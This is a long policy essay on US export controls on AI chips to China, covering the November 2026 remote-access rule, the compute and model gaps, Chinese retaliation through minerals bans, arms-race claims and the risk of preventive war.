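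All these estimates put China far behind the United States, and the size of the gap depends on what is counted. The Institute for Progress gives the United States about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that Epoch AI's 2025 estimates gave the United States about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, a ratio of less than five to one. But China's total is growing fast despite the controls. Tao also reports that in 2025 IDC expected China to reach 2,782 exaflops in 2028. If the new forecast is right, China will nearly reach that total two years early, though Inspur sells servers and so has some interest in a high forecast.

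### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. It also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and customers from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes.

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. With operations counted in trillions, its score on this measure is

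1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, and the score comes out the same. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The same threshold allows fewer of the newer chips. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

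A Chinese company cannot stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several linked data centres, because the rule counts their chips together. It could still rent from several unconnected data centres. That would not help much with training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but the company could easily run a finished model that way, since each site can answer different customers.

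For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips no matter whom the data centre serves. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments each month, but they still need a licence if they rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

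Before shipping chips, a supplier must collect the data centre's checks on the customers who rent from it, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use unless the supplier first clears up the doubt. This is a considerable change, because CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or identify them to the government.

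Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau's guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026). Operators that carry on without a licence face "future export restrictions", which is a strong threat to a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but less so if it is content with the chips it has.

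Because the rule covers only exports, it also does not reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to address this gap. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent chips in other countries anyway, because Washington can watch them more easily in the United States.

It is unclear whether the rule would survive in court. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise that selling computing power was outside its rules, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The bureau now says that part of the ban has applied since 2023, where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies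 that broke this rule to report themselves.

Enforcement is just as doubtful. The bureau will judge applications case by case but has not said what criteria it will use. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead.

Before the rule appeared, the Institute for Progress expected China to have the equivalent of 8.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule worked perfectly and removed every rented chip, China would still have the equivalent of 6 million, 30 per cent more than it has now. That would sharply slow the growth of China's compute without stopping it. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies would smuggle more chips or Beijing would let in the H200s.

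### How far behind the models are

The best Chinese models score as well across dozens of tests as the best American models did about six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress arrives at the same figure using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure that combines the results of many tests into one score.

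Stanford University's AI Index makes the gap look much smaller. It put the leading Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the leading American one in March 2026, with 1,464 points to 1,503, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. The points come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The percentage means very little. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model would change the percentage without changing any vote. The difference of 39 points is more informative. On the usual formula for such ratings, the probability that a voter prefers the American model is

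1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. Both models can presumably answer many of the voters' questions well, in which case the votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

Government testers have concentrated on those tasks. A joint US and UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did significantly worse in cyber operations than the newest American models, Heffernan reports. The US government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek also found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute cited outside estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but so are some American ones, so these estimates are only a rough guide to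 the gap between the countries.

Security agencies will care more about a gap in hacking ability than about which chatbot people prefer. Their tests are also harder to prepare for, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests but not to tasks they have never seen. None of these measures covers models that American companies use internally but have not released, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

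### What the compute gap does to the models

Using the Epoch index, the Institute for Progress calculates that America's 16-to-1 lead in compute should put it about 13 months ahead of China, but that Chinese companies make up roughly half of this through distillation, leaving a gap of six and a half months. If so, stopping distillation would hold China back about as much as the entire American advantage in training compute does now.

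That conclusion depends on the 13-month figure, which comes from a model of how progress works. Compute may matter less than the institute assumes. Chinese engineers may also get more out of each chip, which would close part of the gap even without any copying.

The institute's figures allow a rough estimate of the November rule's effect. If 16 times as much compute gives a 13-month lead, each month of lead takes about 24 per cent more compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced training. By this calculation, losing them would set China back by a little under two months, while ChinaTalk's own headline estimate is six. The loss could have a larger effect than the chips' share suggests, because a developer needs a very large group of linked chips to train a leading model and may have no other. But the difference between two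 months and six shows how uncertain these forecasts are.

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule would slow training of the company's Hunyuan models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company's shortage could get worse over the next two years.

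These statements are good evidence, because a listed company has little to gain from telling investors that its products will be late. Companies might exaggerate a shortage to win state support or excuse a weak model, but their behaviour fits what they say. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions when its servers were almost at capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. This also shows that a shortage of compute can limit how many people use a model even when the model is excellent. None of the measures of the gap would capture that effect.

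Others are more confident. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". But by late November Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, according to a Reuters report that Lin cites.

The November rule cannot have caused much of that delay. Observers had expected GLM-5.5 in November, and existing providers have until February to get their licences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers a better explanation in Lin's article. He expects American efforts to block distillation to affect some Chinese developers first, because they use other models' outputs in the last stages of training. The loss of rented chips should come later and affect the first and longest stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. A person familiar with Moonshot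 told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad.

### Whether the controls backfire

Nvidia argues that the controls have helped its Chinese rivals. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 per cent to 50. In his view, companies like Huawei gain the sales Nvidia loses and spend the revenue on better chips, while Chinese programmers learn to write software for Huawei's hardware. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, but a protected home market has helped many industries grow.

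Export controls have cost American companies sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 chips and parts it could no longer sell to China, after the US government began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The best evidence for companies in general comes from a 2024 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which covered American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' market value fell about $130 billion below what the economists would otherwise have expected, and their profits, borrowing and employment declined. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The economists found no sign that the suppliers had made up for this with new business at home or in friendly countries.

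The controls cost American companies a great deal, but this doesn't show that they weaken American AI. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to January 2025 because demand elsewhere was strong. When a manufacturer can sell every chip it makes, it sells the chips it can't sell in China to someone else, and mainly loses future customers. Companies that sell chipmaking machines probably suffer more, because far fewer buyers can take China's place.

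Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make a broader version of the argument in a Lawfare essay, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. They say the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build cheap, open and self-sufficient technology and give it away. Each part of this claim needs different evidence.

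The shortage of chips seems to have encouraged efficiency. A company with few chips has more reason to find ways of training a good model on them, and DeepSeek did so in 2024. But it also published its methods, which American companies could use on far more chips. Efficiency helps a company with little compute catch up only if rivals with more compute fail to copy it. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan attributed China's focus on efficient models and practical uses of AI partly to limited compute and capital, and partly to Beijing's own priorities.

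The link to open-weight models is also plausible, because a company that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world can publish its model and let them run it themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Chinese open-weight models went from handling less than 2 per cent of the text on OpenRouter in late 2024 to handling most of it, and that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models and compare prices, so they are a poor sample of all users. Publishing models for free also brings in little money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

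Graylin and Rosenwasser rely heavily on what happened after Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders, and projects in Brazil and Japan soon followed. The advertising may well have been a response to the restrictions, but Zhipu must have trained the model long before them. The episode is better evidence that customers fear losing access to American models than that chip controls have backfired.

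The claim about self-sufficiency is the hardest to judge. Beijing set up a large state fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later, so it wanted independence long before the controls of 2022. Chinese technology companies were less committed to this goal and bought Nvidia's chips because those chips were better. The controls gave them a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, so they came to need the domestic industry that the government was already trying to build.

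Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200 after Washington approved sales of the chip to China, which is not what we would expect if the controls were the only reason for the plan. By then, China may have wanted its own chips whatever Washington did, in which case tighter controls now would speed up its chip industry very little. Or three years of controls may have taught China not to rely on a supply that Washington could cut off again. In that case, the controls did speed up the industry, but relaxing them would no longer undo the effect.

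Four years after the first controls, Chinese factories still struggle with memory and advanced circuits, partly because the controls also cover the machines the factories need. The controls may therefore have made China try harder while slowing its progress.

### What a comparison would need

The New York Fed's economists estimated the cost to American suppliers by comparing companies whose customers came under the controls with similar companies whose customers did not. The same method can't measure the effect on China's AI, because we can't observe how China would have done if it had kept buying Nvidia's chips freely after 2022. The controls may have stopped China from closing the gap of six and a half months, or the gap may have been the same without them.

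The timing of the controls is not much help in judging their effect either. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each new rule, bought weaker versions that the rules allowed, and then rented better ones abroad. In practice, they faced much weaker controls than those on paper, so the narrowing of the gap in 2024 and 2025 is only weak evidence that full controls would fail. New training methods and increased distillation in those years could also each have narrowed the gap on their own.

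The November rule may provide a better test, because it will affect some Chinese companies more than others. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on data centres abroad. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. If the rule matters, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek during 2027. The comparison will be imperfect, because Alibaba has a stockpile of Nvidia chips and a rich parent business, while Moonshot has to keep raising money from investors. American companies' efforts to block distillation over the same months could also affect the results.

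## Whether China answers the controls by racing harder

If chip controls fuel an arms race, we would expect China to respond to them by putting more effort into AI. The timing of Chinese and American measures since 2023 leaves little doubt that China responds. But much of the response has been trade retaliation, such as a ban on selling gallium, which hurts American factories but does not improve Chinese AI models. It is harder to show that the controls increased China's effort in AI, because China had set out to lead in AI and make its own chips years before the controls began in 2022.

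### The record since 2023

In a spiral, a government adopts a measure because it expects the measure to make it safer, so it should be reluctant to drop it while it is still afraid. A government that is bargaining adopts a measure because it hurts the other side, and will drop it in exchange for sufficient concessions. One ban can serve both purposes, but what it covers and how readily Beijing gives it up help distinguish the two motives.

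| American move | Chinese move | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | 20 October 2023: licences required to export some kinds of graphite | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: controls on chipmaking tools and fast memory | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: high tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: licences required to export seven rare earths | 2 |
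| 29 September 2025: controls extended to affiliates of listed companies | 9 October 2025: broad controls on rare earths and batteries | 10 |
| 16 November 2026: the remote-access rule | 24 November 2026: the minerals ban stays suspended for two more months | 8 |

The short gaps between American and Chinese measures are weaker evidence of cause and effect than they look. Washington acts against Chinese companies so often that a Chinese measure will usually come soon after an American one, whether or not it is a response. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 264 Chinese companies added to the US Entity List in 2024, about one for every working day, compared with an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018.

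The table also doesn't show how little China retaliated against the first chip controls, in October 2022. They were the sharpest break with earlier policy, yet China responded mainly with a complaint at the World Trade Organization two months later. It may have felt provoked but had no means ready to retaliate. In 2020 China passed an export control law modelled on the American one, but according to CSIS it only began to require licences for particular raw materials in 2023.

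The December 2024 exchange fits both explanations. China banned sales of dual-use goods to the US armed forces or for military purposes, and stopped most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to anyone in the United States. Gallium and germanium go into chips and military sensors, and antimony goes into ammunition. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and mines 36 per cent of its antimony, and that it imposed the minerals ban in retaliation for the new chip controls. In November 2025 Beijing suspended the minerals ban for a year, but it has never suspended the military one, as Global Times (2026) confirms. A government worried about a rival's weapons would keep the military ban, and Washington gives a similar reason for its own controls, but Beijing has treated the minerals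 ban as something to trade.

The export restrictions that China and the United States imposed in spring 2025 were mostly bargaining moves. China restricted seven rare earths, metals whose uses include strong magnets for motors and missiles, in response to tariffs unrelated to AI. CSIS reports that China stopped all rare-earth exports in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Ethane has no clear bearing on national security, so officials presumably chose it because China needed it. In June the two governments eased most of these restrictions. China agreed to license rare-earth exports, and in return the United States lifted its new controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

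The exchange that autumn looks more like a spiral. The American rule of 29 September extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Washington could call this closing a loophole, while Beijing saw many more companies come under US controls during a truce. China copied American methods in its response. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that China claimed authority over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China also applied its own 50 per cent ownership rule. A spokesman for its commerce ministry cited both the danger that buyers would divert the materials and the American rule as reasons for the controls.

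But Chinese officials could hardly have drafted six detailed announcements in ten days that fell mostly during a national holiday. They had probably prepared much of the package beforehand, in which case the American rule affected its timing and its clause on subsidiaries more than the rest. The controls also covered a wide range of commercial goods whether or not they had a military use, which makes sense if Beijing wanted leverage before Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October.

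After the meeting in Busan, the United States suspended its affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended the October controls. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the US government had since paused practically every export-control measure that might affect China. The two governments backed down because each had learned how much the other could hurt it. If they had been acting mainly out of fear, they would have found it hard to do so, since nothing in Busan had shown either that the other was harmless.

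That should somewhat reassure defenders of the controls, since it suggests that retaliation need not keep escalating. But the damage still spreads to other countries, because a government that has built a system of export controls can use it in disputes unrelated to chips. In January 2026, after a dispute over Taiwan, China restricted exports to Japan, and CSIS reports that its sales of rare earths there fell by 78 per cent in the first two months.

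### Why China extended the suspension

The truce rested on an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Each side could accuse the other of breaking it. American officials had complained for months that too few rare-earth magnets were arriving, and too slowly. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry said this went against what the two leaders had agreed and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

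The United States did persist, and a week later China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. If fear were driving a spiral, we would expect China to have imposed a new restriction that week, or at least ended the suspension. We would expect the same from simple bargaining, because Washington had withdrawn its side of the deal while China was still keeping its own. China could also have retaliated easily by letting the suspension expire on 27 November, which was approaching.

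The length of the extension partly explains this. Beijing suspended the minerals ban for a year in 2025, but this time it extended the suspension by only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences under the chip rule. Beijing can therefore see how strictly Washington intends to enforce the rule, and what it offers on tariffs, before deciding whether to reinstate the minerals ban.

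China may also have doubted that the rule would last. The day before the extension, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls who had resigned as head of Nvidia earlier that month, return to the job. The Chinese scholar Chen Hong, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributed the rule to political pressure and struggles between departments in Washington. If Xi's advisers think the same, they have reason to wait for the next reversal.

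A week or two of Chinese restraint is consistent with slow escalation. On 25 November, Washington gave China another grievance by announcing plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. If the minerals ban returned in January, it would therefore be hard to attribute to the chip rule alone.

### China's plans before and after 2022

Critics who argue that the controls accelerated China's AI effort need to show that China did more than it would have done without them. China's plans to advance in AI predate the chip controls. It already had *Made in China 2025* when the State Council announced in 2017, five years before the controls, that China would become a world leader in AI by 2030.

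Fundraising by China's main state chip fund allows a rough comparison of spending before and after the 2022 controls. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. This suggests a modest acceleration after 2022, but American pressure may already have increased the second round, so it does not show what China would have spent without that pressure. China raised that round a few months after the United States restricted Huawei, and a year after an American ban nearly closed the telecoms company ZTE. The fund's totals also leave out spending by local governments and private companies, which spend a great deal on chips.

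CSIS says the controls made China accelerate "significantly" and brought into line companies and officials who had been less committed to replacing American technology. It offers no statistical test, but it describes how Beijing responded in 2025 when the United States cut off chip-design software and restored it within weeks. Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies during the ban, and its sense of urgency continued after the ban ended. If that is right, even a brief control can permanently speed up substitution.

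The economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had drifted apart in different fields during the first two decades of this century. In fields where the two had drifted further apart, Chinese companies tended to produce more patents but be less productive. The data predate the AI chip controls, and the association may not be causal, since Chinese industrial policy could have caused both the separation and the patents. Still, it is a reason not to treat increased effort as evidence of success.

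China also pushed for its own chips when American pressure was easing. The ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres became known just after the Busan truce. Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* adds that local governments were cutting the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half, after technology companies complained that Chinese chips used more power than Nvidia's. These discounts in effect paid companies to accept worse chips while Washington was debating whether to let them buy better ones. Like China's later reluctance to import the H200, this could reflect either a long-standing ambition to make its own chips or a lesson learned from the controls.

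Investors seem to think controls help China's chipmakers and hurt its AI developers. The Business Times reported that the day after the remote-access rule appeared, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent, while shares in the developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by up to 6.5 and 6.8 per cent. One day's share prices are a crude measure, but the pattern is plausible because cutting off foreign chips makes Chinese ones more valuable and training a model more expensive.

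The best evidence that the controls sped up China's efforts concerns chips. There is much less evidence that they changed what China wants from AI. The AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the government's most detailed national AI strategy, aims mainly to spread AI through industry and public services. It closely resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 plan to do the same with the internet.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

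In Washington, the race with China often means a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this story a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper he wrote with three colleagues, sets out the evidence.

The AI Plus initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which mattered because everyone used them. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine more intelligent than people. And the state has not gathered the country's chips into one programme, as it would need to do to seriously pursue AGI the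 American way.

That method is to train ever larger models with ever more compute. Chinese opinion is more divided. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that larger language models will be enough, and he and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A government that agreed with them would put its money into robots and care less about having the largest data centre.

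Funding figures suggest the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Some signs suggest that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to its development. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says that China will explore ways to develop AGI, without favouring any one approach. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they are pursuing it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Such statements help companies attract staff and investors, which is a reason to discount them, but people in Washington discount similar statements by American companies much less.

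Rendall and colleagues cite the lack of secrecy as a reason to doubt that a race is under way, but that argument is getting weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The proposed ban on exporting models trained on core data, from October 2026, would be another step towards treating AI as a state secret. Both measures could also be meant to protect against American spying or pressure, and neither shows that a superintelligence project exists.

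On balance, the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on what the Chinese state is doing now, but it doesn't show what China would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, the controls may be part of the reason China is not racing, and a defender could say that they are working. A critic would answer that China chose to concentrate on applications before the controls began. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sees the AI Plus plan as very much in line with how the party imagined AI six years earlier, which supports the critic.

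Whether China races also depends on how its leaders see American intentions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it is direct evidence of how race talk might weaken the people in Beijing who favour caution.

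### Who gains from the race story

Much of the American talk about an AI race comes from companies with something to sell. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told Trump that America had to win "the AI war".

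Companies also use China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign arguing that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington, if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done.

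Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in tougher policy exaggerated a foreign threat. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, for example, American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show what a company is training inside them, so an exaggerated claim about Chinese AI could go uncorrected for much longer.

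A financial motive does not make a claim false, and the lobbying explains the chip controls less well than it explains opposition to safety rules. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls and fought them, while saying it wanted America to win. Transformer traces the 2022 controls largely to officials and researchers who worried that AGI might come soon and give one country lasting dominance. Several had worked at research organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors, but Dario Amodei's writings suggest that he also believes in them.

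Biden's officials used this story to argue for withholding chips, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, used the same story to argue for selling them, so that the world would run on American technology. Exaggerating the threat therefore raises general suspicion but doesn't always lead to tighter controls.

Politicians invoke a race with China for their own reasons. In September 2026, when American AI companies were themselves calling for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson said hurried regulation would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes both men, and a Chinese official could easily read their remarks as a sign that the United States intends to race.

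### Beijing's own account

Chinese officials describe their measures as a response to the threat posed by American ones. The foreign ministry accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. Chinese commentators describe China's controls as limited and predictable. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, told Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent instability, and that the November extension showed "goodwill and flexibility".

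A stronger version of this case mirrors the American argument from uncertainty. China cannot verify what the United States intends. It has seen Washington cut off Huawei, and then the whole country, from advanced chips, and later sell exemptions for a share of the revenue. It has also heard American officials say that they want the largest possible lead. A government in this position would be reckless to depend on American chips. It would want its own supply and, until that was ready, a way to make further cutoffs painful, which China has in its minerals.

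This is a good argument for building a chip industry and for holding some means of retaliation in reserve. It is a weaker argument for China's October 2025 controls, which reached companies all over the world and covered many goods without regard to military use. Beijing accuses Washington of doing the same. China had also used minerals as leverage before there were any chip controls. In 2010 its rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

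Beijing applies similar reasoning to calls for slower AI development. In 2026 Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" over AI and said countries must work together to prevent it. But Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees proposals to slow down as an American effort to secure dominance. Amodei gave China reason for this suspicion that September, when he urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they could slow down without losing it. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. A Chinese leader who took the risks of AI seriously could still refuse a slowdown that kept the democracies ahead.

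Chinese state media sometimes publish a more balanced account than the ministries give. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. He accepts that American concerns reflect a real technological rivalry, but thinks that talk of a race can create one.

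### How each side's moves look to the other

The spiral model depends on people failing to notice how their own country's precautions look from abroad. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this with Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek in survey experiments in the United States and China, published in 2024. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so that they could trace differences in the answers to the wording. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents.

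They also tested a common remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side. This changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Someone who tries to imagine what a rival wants may conclude that it wants something threatening. According to the summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page for Quek, the exercise can backfire when people feel that their country's identity or goals are under threat. For instance, an American who thinks hard about Beijing's view of Taiwan may become more alarmed.

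Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other reassurances in surveys of both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider factors that theorists expect to calm such fears, including economic ties, nuclear deterrence and the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, and reminded them that each country fears the other. None of this readily reduced the sense of threat either. If governments think as the public does, explaining that chip controls are defensive will not persuade many people in Beijing, even if it is true.

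The results might not carry over to officials, who know more than the public and have advisers to correct them. But Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much the two groups differ. In other experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. Culture may add to the difficulty. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers, reviews research on how people in China and the United States differ in perceiving their surroundings and each other's point of view, and warns against assuming that a rival thinks as Americans do.

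It may be easier to help leaders back down than to change what their publics fear. During the trade war, Quek and John Koo tested ways for the Chinese government to present a concession to its own people as a win. Some of them reduced public disapproval of backing down. Zhou's talk of "goodwill and flexibility" presents the minerals extension in a similar way. But Quek and Koo also found that the effect could fail when the US government claimed a win in the same terms, even if the United States had backed down. American officials who call the truce a victory for their side may therefore make it harder for Beijing to extend it again in January.

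## Whether the controls make war more likely

China is unlikely to go to war over a refused export licence, but some critics think chip controls raise the risk of war less directly. China might attack to stop the United States from gaining a lasting lead in AI. It might become more willing to attack Taiwan, whose factories make the best chips, once it can no longer buy them. Or it might see the controls as the start of an economic siege and fight before it grows weaker.

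### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and it can make sense even when neither side misunderstands the other. James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that, to avert a war, a state about to become much stronger might promise not to abuse its power, but nothing would force it to keep its word. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now.

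A government would choose such an attack only if it thought that its rival was close to a decisive advantage, that an attack would prevent this or delay it long enough to matter, and that it could bear the consequences. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research institute RAND, judge that the absolute probability of such a war is low. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A retitled version of the paper also considers whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will be very powerful, so experts who persuade them of this may make an attack more likely.

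Chinese leaders do not seem strongly convinced that a decisive advantage is near, and their main government plans treat AI as something to spread through the economy. But Americans have given them reasons to change their minds. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that military superiority through AI could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power. So the better chip controls work, the more reason China has to be afraid. A gap of six months probably would not frighten anyone into war, but a gap of several years might if AI were improving very fast.

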